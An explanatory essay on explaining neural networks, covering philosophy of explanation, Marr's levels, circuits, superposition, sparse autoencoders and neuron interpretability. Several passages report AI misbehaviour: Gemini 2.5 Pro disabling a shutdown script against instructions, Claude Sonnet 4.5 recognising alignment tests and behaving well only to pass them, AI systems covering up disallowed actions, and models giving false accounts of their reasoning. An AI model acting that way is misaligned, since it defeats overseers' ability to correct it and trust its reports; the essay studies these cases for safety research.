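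The argument relies on Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting something by treating it as a rational agent. Assuming that a chess computer "wants" to win and "knows" the rules is a much quicker way to predict its next move than studying its electronics or code. In a network that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, the learned rules can play the role of beliefs, though Zerilli does not claim that machines literally have beliefs. Suppose one such rule is "high risk if the offence is more serious than category 8 and the prisoner is over 21". Someone who knows this rule can challenge it, and can also predict that an 18-year-old who committed a category 7 offence will not score as high-risk under it.

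Zerilli requires an explanation of this kind to be short enough to follow and to predict the system's behaviour about as well as people's stated reasons predict theirs. The wolf classifier's reason, that snow means wolf, meets both requirements, even though it is obviously a bad one. The counting story also meets them as long as the equality network receives only 0s and 1s. The story is tolerable for judging whether the network's answers are justified, which is Zerilli's concern, but it would mislead an engineer who wanted to alter the network.

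Zerilli discusses a case in which an explanation could mislead even the person affected by a decision. A risk model may use age and criminal record but not race, which is correlated with both. An explanation based on race might predict the model's scores well even though the model never received race as an input. Zerilli calls this "in some measure misleading" but valuable, since it exposes the correlation. A prisoner who wants to contest the score would need to know whether the model used race itself or only factors correlated with it.

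Knowing a system's reasons is sometimes not enough. One medical system learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. They recover more often because doctors treat them more aggressively, not because asthma protects them. Nobody can evaluate the system's reason without knowing this, and Zerilli accepts that such cases, along with malfunctions, call for a deeper explanation. Zerilli also assumes that the systems in question are too simple to have deceptive motives. This assumption suits a classifier that outputs risk scores, but a language model can write a false account of its own reasoning, so people who rely on the reasons it gives need other evidence for them.

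### Understanding the world through a network

Scientists often want to understand the phenomenon a network predicts, such as a disease, more than the network itself. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to this is *link uncertainty* rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

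Sullivan starts with a transparent model. In the 1970s, Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated. This explained how mild preferences *could possibly* segregate a city, but not why any actual city was segregated. Explaining that took evidence about real people's preferences, which came about twenty years later, and not more knowledge of how the coins moved.

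Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin, and its link is strong because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. Deep Patient, trained on the records of about 700,000 patients, predicts 78 conditions but does poorly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little. The network may therefore be tracking doctors' decisions as well as diseases. The third network guessed people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, although they admitted that it also picked up on grooming and the conventions of profile pictures. Sullivan concludes that the strength of the link, rather than opacity, explains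 why the three networks differ in how much understanding they provide.

The comparison shows that the link between a model and what it models matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless. In the melanoma case, most of the understanding comes from dermatology. Sullivan suggests that the network could also reveal new visual signs of disease, but someone would first have to find out which signs it uses.

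Beisbart also argues that a network's predictions may explain nothing, even when there is excellent evidence that the network tracks real correlations. One group of researchers trained networks to forecast the weather with almost no meteorological knowledge, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Such a forecast can be written as an argument: the weather now is such and such; weather changes in the way the network's function specifies; so the weather later will be such and such. This argument contains no law or cause, whereas a conventional simulation has the equations of fluid flow among its premises. The network may contain an explanation too, but until someone finds it, scientists cannot accept it, justify it or draw inferences from it.

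Beisbart discusses an apparent counterexample in which researchers trained a network on planetary orbits and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had built Newton's second and third laws into the network, so Beisbart describes the result as "explanation in, explanation out".

Beisbart allows that scientists can learn about causes by running a model repeatedly. Knüsel and Baumberger ran a climate model based on machine learning with and without human influence, and it reproduced the observed warming only when that influence was included. They could therefore answer one of Woodward's questions without looking inside the model. This method works only if the model captures the relationship correctly and no unrecorded cause changes along with the input, and scientists must already know a good deal of climate science to tell whether these conditions hold.

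### Prediction against understanding

If the most accurate models are also the hardest to follow, scientists might have to choose between predicting and understanding. Mazviita Chirimuuta has argued that neuroscience faces this choice. An older method estimates arm movements from brain activity with a simple formula, while a newer neural network predicts the movements better but is much harder to follow. Chirimuuta thinks the network's equations, even if researchers could write them out, would have too many terms to give anyone an intuitive sense of how the system behaves.

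Crook and Kästner reply that this confuses how easy a model is to understand with how much people can understand by using it. In their example, a quantity depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two of them, and he understands it perfectly. Alice's model contains all five, but she mixes up the multipliers and always forgets the last factor. As an illustration, if the true formula is 0.8f₁ + 0.9f₂ + 0.7f₃ + 0.2f₄ + 0.1f₅ and the factors are 3, 1, 5, 5 and 1, the correct value is 7.9. Bob gets 4, while Alice, who swaps the first two multipliers and drops the fifth term, gets 8.0. Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, Alice understands the phenomenon better.

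The example shows that the trade-off is not inevitable, but it measures understanding by prediction alone and gives Alice a model whose terms already correspond to real factors. A trained network comes without labels that link its parts to real factors. Crook and Kästner recognise this difficulty and say that whether complex models deepen understanding is an empirical question.

Their main evidence that researchers can recover the missing labels is a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The part that detects curves has more than 50,000 parameters, but researchers found that they implement an algorithm that can be described in a few sentences, and then rebuilt that part by hand. Neuroscientists have since noticed that cells in one visual area of the macaque brain respond most strongly to patterns much like those that excite single units in InceptionV1. They propose using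 artificial networks to predict how groups of these cells respond to colour boundaries, and then testing the predictions in living animals.

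## Levels of explanation: task, algorithm and mechanism

The list of parameters in InceptionV1's curve detector and the short description of its algorithm are both correct, but they describe the detector at different *levels*, and anyone who explains a network has to choose one. Most discussions of levels go back to the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that fully understanding an information-processing system requires being able to describe it in three ways.

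### One machine, three descriptions

Marr's *computational* level concerns what a machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. His example was a cash register, which adds because addition fits how shopping works. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the bill should not depend on the order in which goods reach the till or on whether the customer pays for everything at once or in two piles. Someone who buys an item and then returns it should end up having paid nothing. Marr took these four rules to define addition, but combining prices a and b as ∛(a³ + b³) also satisfies them and would charge about 4.50 for items priced at 3 and 4. A further rule, that two of the same item cost twice as much as one, excludes this alternative.

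The *algorithmic* level concerns how the machine represents numbers and the steps it uses to add them. A cash register that uses decimal digits can add from the right and carry a 1 whenever a column passes 9, while one that uses binary digits carries whenever a column passes 1. The *implementational* level concerns the physical parts, which may be gears or transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as a cash register, even though the physical parts are entirely different.

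At the computational level, the equality network outputs whether two pairs are both "same" or both "different". The purpose of this task comes from psychologists, who want a task that depends on relations and not on particular shapes. At the algorithmic level, the network represents each pair by the distance between its members, takes the gap between the two distances and subtracts a correction. Causal abstraction gives a formal account of what it takes for a network to carry out such an algorithm. If all inputs are 0s and 1s, the counting story correctly describes the task and is false only as a claim about the algorithm, so a critic and a defender of the story could both be right if they had different levels in mind.

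The implementational level is less clear-cut for a neural network than for a till. The first two hidden units implement the calculation of d₁₂, but a unit is a piece of mathematics that a chip carries out. Researchers usually treat the units as the parts that matter, but the chip also matters when it causes the behaviour, as with the 8-bit chip that rounded 0.99 up to 1.

### Four questions and the people who ask them

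Zednik connects Marr's levels with four questions. The computational level covers *what* a system does and *why*, the algorithmic level *how* it does it, and the implementational level *where* in the system each step happens. Zednik uses a bank's loan-risk system as an example. Roughly, bank staff ask what the system does, applicants and regulators ask why, and engineers ask how and where.

| Level | Question | Answer for the equality network | Example from the bank |
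|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What? | It labels two pairs "alike" or "not alike" | What does an output of 0.794 mean? |
| Computational | Why? | The task tests for a grasp of relations | Does a foreign birthplace raise the score? |
| Algorithmic | How? | It compares the distances within the pairs | Which variables does the system compute along the way? |
| Implementational | Where? | The first two hidden units carry d₁₂ and the next two carry d₃₄ | Which parts of the system hold those variables? |

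Heatmaps and LIME relate a network's output to its input, so they help explain what the network does and why. Explaining how and where it does this requires methods that search for features inside the network.

Zednik regards explanations at all these levels as equally legitimate, though which one is useful depends on who is asking. One can explain a computer's state by the magnetisation of its hardware, by the binary digits stored there, or by what those digits represent, and none of these is more real than the others.

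### Parts, activities and organisation

Many philosophers of science hold that biologists explain mostly by describing mechanisms and only rarely by citing laws. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined a mechanism as *entities* and *activities* organised so that they regularly produce changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. In the heart, the entities include chambers and valves, and the activities include contracting and opening. A list of these parts and what each one does would not explain how the heart pumps, because blood moves forward only if the valves are in the right places and open at the right times.

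Mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms. For example, a muscle cell in the heart contracts by means of its own parts. Marr's levels are different because they don't divide a system into parts. A cash register's algorithm is another description of the whole machine. Biologists don't continue their explanations down to particle physics. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, notes that practical considerations and people's interests determine where a mechanistic explanation stops.

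Rabiza argues that neural networks suit this kind of explanation. An image classifier starts with an image and a fixed set of weights and finishes with a probability for each label. Its entities are units, groups of units and layers, and its activities are operations such as applying ReLU. Rabiza assumes that units are abstractions from the hardware and sets aside the question of whether something purely mathematical can count as an entity. This seems acceptable, because researchers can change a unit's activation and observe the effect, which is how they would test any supposed part of a mechanism.

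Finding the right parts is harder, because studying a single unit often reveals little about how it contributes to the network's behaviour. Rabiza recommends three steps. *Decomposition* breaks the system into candidate parts and its task into smaller tasks. *Localisation* identifies which parts perform which of those tasks. *Recomposition*, which is optional, builds a working model from the results.

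One of Rabiza's cases is the study of curve detection in InceptionV1, which Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021. Certain units in the network's fifth convolutional layer respond to curves. A convolutional layer detects the same small patterns at every position in an image. The researchers decomposed the network by visualising what the units in the first five layers responded to, labelling them, and sorting each layer's units into families. They then localised the work by displaying the weights from one layer's units to a particular unit in a later layer, and traced these connections back to the input.

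The researchers found that units sensitive to light and dark stripes at a particular angle, known as Gabor filters, feed into units that detect rough lines. Those feed into detectors of lines and simple curves, which feed into the curve detectors. A set of parts and connections said to produce a behaviour in this way is called a *circuit*. The network's designers had not specified this circuit, so a diagram of the architecture would not have shown it. For the recomposition, the researchers used their account to write the weights of new curve detectors from scratch.

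Recomposition is a demanding test because building from an account can expose what the account leaves out. A copy of the equality network built from the description "it takes the gap between two distances" would label all sixteen original inputs correctly. But it would get (2, 0, 1, 0) wrong where the original gets it right, which would reveal the missing correction. The account of curve detection was complete enough to build from, but it covers one small part of one network, and people already had a word for what that part does.

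### Whether a short description exists

The mechanistic strategy assumes that an account of how the weights produce the behaviour exists and is short enough for people to follow. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, doubts this. In a mature science, people can often assign a question to a definite scale, such as the cell or the atom, but with a deep network it is frequently unclear whether a behaviour comes from single units, interactions between layers, the training procedure, the data or some combination.

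Nguyen adds that the computation may be so complex and widely distributed that no short description of it exists. People explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires without knowing any neuroscience, but Nguyen thinks this approach is hard to apply to artificial systems. That leaves an explanatory gap between low-level mechanisms and high-level behaviour. If scientists cannot close it, they may have to stop treating explanation as a central requirement or relax the demand that people can understand the explanations.

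Nguyen grants that deep learning has some short, predictive laws, but these concern training. *Scaling laws* describe how a network's error falls as a power of quantities such as the computation used to train it. If the exponent were −0.05, for example, ten times the computation would multiply the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Engineers can use such a law to forecast the result of an expensive training run, but not to find out how the resulting network recognises a bird.

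Simple counting supports part of Nguyen's worry. A function that turns n yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer can be written as a table of 2ⁿ answers, which takes 2ⁿ bits. There are far fewer short descriptions than functions, so fewer than one function in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its table. With twenty inputs, the table has over a million entries, and almost none of the functions has a much shorter description.

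Trained networks are not typical functions, though. A complete table for images of a thousand black-or-white pixels would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, whereas a network with a million weights might classify such images well, so the weights are already an extremely compressed description. Whether people can compress them further is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between parts of the same network. A language model that can name the capitals of 190 countries has to store 190 facts, and any complete description of the model has to include them. But the procedure it uses to look up a capital may be short, like the instructions for using a telephone directory.

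Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, but presents this view as a working hypothesis. In the original InceptionV1, researchers could easily interpret almost none of the units in the last layer. Cammarata trained versions with ordinary architectural improvements, without changing the size or the training data, and found 99–100% of that layer's units easy to interpret. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, only about 2–4% of cases remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that the exact figures depend on what one counts as a single job for a unit. The results also address only half of Nguyen's objection, because clear labels for a million units would make each unit readable without giving a short account of how they work together.

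Nguyen may also be too pessimistic about explanations at the top level. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was given maths problems and warned that it would be shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They explained the behaviour in terms of the model's instructions and correctly predicted the effect of changing them, without examining any activations. This worked because the written reasoning revealed the conflict, which it may not do in other cases.

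### Doing without internal representations

Faries and Raja consider one theory of cognition unsuitable for deep networks. It holds that cognition consists of computations on internal representations, which are states that stand for things. Cognitive scientists who accept this theory ask which group of units performs which step and what the network represents. To Faries and Raja, these questions seem unanswerable for deep networks. As a result, researchers either apply an unsuitable theory or use the networks as engineering tools without any theory.

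Their alternative comes from *ecological psychology*, a school founded by James Gibson, which explains perception by informative patterns in the environment that an animal can pick up directly, without building a model of the world. A standard example is judging when an approaching ball will arrive. If the ball moves at a constant speed, the time left is roughly the angle it takes up in the field of view divided by how fast that angle is growing. A ball that takes up 2 degrees and is growing by 1 degree per second will arrive in about 2 seconds. An animal that responds to this ratio can catch the ball without working out its size, distance or speed. Researchers taking this approach to a network would look for such patterns in its inputs and study how its activity follows them, instead of asking what each unit stands for.

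The proposal is a useful reminder that part of the explanation may lie in the inputs, as it did when a classifier used snow to identify wolves. But it mostly addresses Marr's computational level. Two networks could respond to the same ratio but calculate it differently, so knowing the ratio would not explain how either network calculates it.

Questions about representation also have answers in at least some networks. In the equality network, the first two hidden units together carry d₁₂, and setting both to 0 changes the output as this reading predicts. There is some evidence for language models too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found that a tool for turning activations into text helped automated investigators examine a deliberately misaligned model. Defenders of the ecological view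 could reply that a unit can carry information without representing anything. In that case, the dispute is largely about what to call the unit's role, and researchers can use the same experiments to identify that role.

### Two laboratories change course

A research team has to decide which levels of explanation to spend its time on, even if philosophers can accept all of them as legitimate. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability long aimed for a complete account of a network's parts and how they interact, but two leading teams have since moved away from that goal.

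In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from complete reverse-engineering to what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls "pragmatic interpretability". The team now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a measurable task that can stand in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. It changed partly because more capable models had made it possible to study more of the important questions experimentally, and partly because progress on the more ambitious work had been disappointing.

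The team lists several obstacles to a complete account. Methods that split activations into simpler components leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Networks also *self-repair*: when researchers disable one part, other parts may compensate and hide what the disabled part normally does. Models now take many steps, choose tokens partly at random and call outside tools, so an account of a single pass through the network covers only a fraction of what they do.

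The team also argues that partial understanding is often enough. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic researchers compared two contrasting prompts to find a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that shifts the model's activations towards or away from some property, in this case awareness of being tested. Subtracting this vector raised the rate to roughly 8%, which exposed the problem even though the researchers did not know in any detail how the model recognised tests.

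Their limited understanding leaves some doubt about the 8%, because subtracting the vector may have had other effects on the model. The DeepMind team describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of this kind of work.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in December 2026. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss problems. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked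 real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to find out why.

The team has also started research that describes model cognition "at different levels of abstraction". This suits investigations, which Lindsey says often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. For example, to learn whether a model took a situation to be a test, investigators need to know what it represented. They may be able to find this out without tracing every weight involved, just as one can find out what number a cash register has stored without studying its transistors.

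### The case for complete accounts

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal view from a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the older goal. It compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives an incomplete and sometimes misleading picture. A proper debugger lets programmers see much more at once and notice assumptions they did not know they were making. The post also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will keep working on future systems.

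There has been measurable progress towards this goal. In 2022, researchers traced a simple behaviour of a language model to a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (separate units of the attention part) with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total. They did not try to explain the model's blocks of ordinary units. In models that OpenAI's researchers trained to have sparse connections, circuits of about half a dozen channels and units explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI's researchers created models that were easier to interpret instead of explaining existing ones. The post's author expects that researchers can extend the technique to existing models.

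Knowledge of mechanisms can have practical benefits that nobody planned. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, with improving a rival type of language model. One reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team accepts that undirected research might produce the most important insights and wants part of the field to pursue it. But it expects too many researchers to choose such work anyway, because they enjoy it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that judging interpretability methods by their scores against simpler methods favours methods that score well over those that produce understanding.

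A commenter on the OpenAI researcher's post doubts that full understanding is possible, because models absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. A more modest goal would be for a person to be able to answer any single question about a model, given enough time to look up the details. But the commenter points out that to be certain of the answer, that person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The same problem limits partial accounts. One well-tested piece of evidence may be enough to show that a model recognised a test, but showing that it will never deceive its users requires showing that no part of the model could make it do so.

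## Features and human concepts

Checking every part of a model requires deciding what counts as a part. Individual units may be a poor choice, because a property that investigators care about, such as whether the model represented a situation as a test, may involve thousands of units at once, each of which may also have other functions. Researchers therefore look for *internal features*, properties that a network represents in its activations and that affect its output. A *concept* is a category that a person can grasp and apply, such as "dog" or "past tense". An internal feature is easiest to explain if it matches a concept, but researchers disagree about where to look for these features.

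### Neurons, directions and non-linear forms

The equality network represents d₁₂, the difference between the members of the first pair, in a different form at each of three stages. In the second hidden layer, d₁₂ is the activation of the third unit. In the first hidden layer, it is split between two units, the first active only when x₁ is larger and the second only when x₂ is larger. Adding their activations and ignoring the other two units gives d₁₂. The information therefore lies along a *direction*, a fixed list of weights for the whole layer, here (1, 1, 0, 0).

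No weighted sum of two binary inputs equals 1 whenever they differ and 0 whenever they match. Getting 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) requires a weight of 1 on each input, but then (1, 1) gives 2 instead of 0. Computing whether the inputs differ therefore requires a nonlinear step, such as taking the absolute value of their difference.

Each of these forms corresponds to a hypothesis about trained networks in general. On the single-neuron hypothesis, every internal feature has its own unit, whose activation is the feature's strength. On the *linear representation hypothesis*, every feature has a direction φ, or a few directions that together make up a *linear subspace*. The activations h are then roughly the sum of the directions, each multiplied by the strength α of its feature:

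h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Under the third hypothesis, at least some features have non-linear forms that cannot be read with a weighted sum. The choice among the three hypotheses also affects whether a proposed algorithm counts as fitting a network, because with a flexible enough non-linear reading, one can find almost any algorithm in a network.

The answer may differ between parts of a network. In a transformer's blocks of ordinary units, the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which gives the units a special status that Barez and colleagues call a *privileged basis*. The *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that every layer adds to, has no such step. Rotating the whole space of these lists and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it would leave the model's outputs unchanged, so a single number in the list is no better a place to look for a feature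 than a mixture of all of them.

A good deal of evidence supports the idea that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. Simple weighted sums of the activations can detect many concepts, and adding a direction often changes the model's behaviour as expected. Barez and colleagues conclude that this linear hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law. One exception is the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a ring, with Sunday next to Monday. The ring lies in a linear subspace, but moving along one direction does not take the model from one day to the next. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues found a more radical exception in small recurrent networks, which marked positions in a sequence by layers of different magnitude, like an onion's.

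*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports two experiments on ordinary language models. In the first, Hewitt trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours, including a negative tone, depending only on how strongly it was added. In the second, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. Neither result should be possible if strength measured how much of a feature is present and features combined by addition.

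In the equality network, the effect of changing a hidden unit can depend on how much it is changed. On the input (0, 0, 1, 0), the first hidden unit is 0 and the answer is "not alike". Setting that unit to 1 changes the answer to "alike", but setting it to 200 changes it back, because the gap of 199 then exceeds the correction of 198.99.

A critic could object that a network might never use these directions in its normal work, because Hewitt optimised the vectors to have these effects. Hewitt replies that there is no better reason to call directions found by other methods natural, and challenges critics to define "natural" in a way that avoids the counterexamples. The experiments don't show how often networks use directions linearly on ordinary inputs, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. But the experiments do undermine the common inference that a vector is the model's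 representation of gloom because adding it makes the model's output gloomy.

### Three features in two dimensions

A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several concepts that seem unrelated. The most famous one, in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. From about 2020 to 2024, most researchers explained such neurons by *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, with one dimension per activation.

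Suppose a layer has two units but must carry three features. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between them:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature's strength, one multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results.

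| Features present | Activations | Reading of f₁ | Reading of f₂ | Reading of f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| f₁ and f₂ | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unwanted numbers are called *interference*. When only one feature is present, a ReLU removes the interference by turning the negative readings into 0. When two are present, each seems half as strong as it is, and when all three are present, they cancel out.

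Superposition works well when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. If each of the three features is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then more than one is present on only about 1% of the inputs that contain any. A network that represented only two of the features, with one unit each, would do worse because it would miss the third every time. If each feature is present on half of inputs, more than one is present on 57% of the inputs that contain any. Interference between features also decreases with more dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the example.

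Both units in the example are polysemantic, since the first responds to all three features and the second to two. But polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. For example, two features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) fit into two dimensions without interference, yet each unit responds to both. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two phenomena, and Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

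### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does use superposition, researchers need a way to recover the directions without knowing them in advance. From 2023, the standard tool was the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first. One half, the encoder, turns the activations h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries should be 0. The other half, the decoder, holds a direction for each entry and tries to rebuild h by adding up the directions in the amounts that z specifies. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

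(size of the error in rebuilding h)² + λ · (sum of the entries of z)

The number λ sets the penalty for using entries. In the example, a decoder with the three original directions can rebuild the activations (0.5, 0.87) exactly from one unit each of f₁ and f₂. These are the correct amounts, unlike the readings of 0.5 each. The encoder has to estimate such amounts in one step, which is fast enough for large models but less exact than a search.

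The penalty also makes the method underestimate feature strengths. If a single feature of strength 1 is present and λ is 0.2, the best solution under the penalty is to report it as 0.9, because this reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Later versions of the method avoid this shrinkage, for example by keeping a fixed number of the largest entries instead of penalizing all of them.

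A worse problem arises if the decoder has room for a fourth direction. It can then use (0.5, 0.87) itself, which rebuilds the activations with a total of 1 instead of 2. Training will favor this entry for "f₁ and f₂ together", and the entries for f₁ and f₂ will stay at zero although both features are present. In trained SAEs, a specific feature can similarly absorb part of a general one, so an entry that seems to mean "dog" may not respond to some breeds.

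In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. By mid-2024, researchers were extracting millions of features from commercial-scale models. Many of these features were easier to label than neurons, and changing some of them changed the model's behaviour. Both findings seemed to support the superposition hypothesis.

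This support was weaker than it looked. Barez and colleagues point out that SAEs can find interpretable features even without superposition. SAEs for networks with random weights can also get summary scores similar to those for trained networks, so a good score does not establish that the network learned the features. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that SAEs do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts.

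### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its early evidence. The preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that left only 2–4% of cases unexplained counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activations separately, as *poles*. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones, and another 7% had two related functions. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

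The contrast is striking, but the two figures come from different models, tools and ways of counting. Counting poles makes some difference by itself. In the three-feature example, the second unit has two jobs, but its positive pole only ever means f₂ and its negative pole f₃. (Counting poles does not rescue the first unit, whose negative pole could mean either.)

The figures depend even more on what counts as a single function. One neuron responds strongly to mentions of the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor will list several functions for it if weak activations count, but only one otherwise. The same neuron also seemed to have unrelated functions until researchers noticed that it often detects that the next word is "boat". Their tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata gives another estimate of about 97% for small samples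 with strong activations, and advises readers to treat any single score as a rough guide.

Much of the case rests on a pattern that Cammarata calls *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron develops new functions from its existing ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the final result might think the neuron combined a spelling with an unrelated phrase.

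This is a good explanation of that neuron, but a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, including cats and cars. A claim that a neuron's jobs are related therefore needs a test that could show it to be false. One test is to check the order in which the jobs appear during training. Another is to predict the neuron's behaviour from a description, which Cammarata's colleagues tried on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

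In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each. A second model, given only the description, could distinguish text on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also disabled neurons and substituted activations that a model predicted from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. They could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

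The first test is fairly easy on random text, where a description that says "Colorado" will pass even if the neuron also fires for Utah. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the results depend on and suggests harder ones, such as gibberish, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Safety researchers care most about unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that hold only for ordinary text would be of limited use to them. Tigges and colleagues themselves accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

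Their paper also reports that the model needs few of its neurons at a time. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so it divides its neurons into groups ("experts") and chooses a few groups for each token. When the researchers kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, the model's error at predicting text rose by 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models with the same limit of 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron had a perfect one-line description, a complete account of one token in the largest model would run to 286,000 lines. The result does not contradict Cammarata's claim about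 individual neurons, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

Some of the disagreement disappears if researchers ask what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by those contexts, but it adds the word "John" in both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

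Other work supports using neurons without settling whether superposition exists. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from SAEs, and traced circuits through the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that models compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream needs compression much more, because it is narrower than the MLP blocks and every layer has to share it, and superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

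If that is right, the connections between neurons can be hard to read even when the neurons themselves are readable. In the three-feature example, a neuron that writes f₁ into the stream also contributes −0.5 to any neuron that reads f₂, so the weights seem to link two features that may be unrelated. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study such links in a trained one-layer transformer. The links are either irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and they note that these links could make a model hard to read even if researchers had a perfect list of its features.

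### Concepts that people lack

A feature may also seem to combine unrelated things because nobody has the concept that unites them. One reader of *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines researchers who have never heard of entropy studying a neuron that tracks it. The neuron responds more when a gas gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, so the researchers conclude that it must be polysemantic.

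A feature that has no name can often still be described in a phrase. For example, the first unit in the equality network's second hidden layer computes ReLU(d₁₂ − d₃₄). English has no word for this, but it can be described as "how much more the first pair differs than the second, if at all". Features that people could not easily describe even in a phrase are harder to explain. Barez and colleagues call these concepts too, using the term broadly for any distinct, reusable unit of information, and say that researchers have hardly explored them.

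In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts. They treat interpretability as a communication problem and propose inventing words for the concepts that humans and machines don't share. A good new word would be general enough to reuse in many contexts but specific enough to convey something precise. Adding a word to a language model is technically simple, since it only requires adding a token and training the list of numbers that represents it. Hewitt and colleagues made one new word that controls the length of a model's responses and another that makes its responses more varied.

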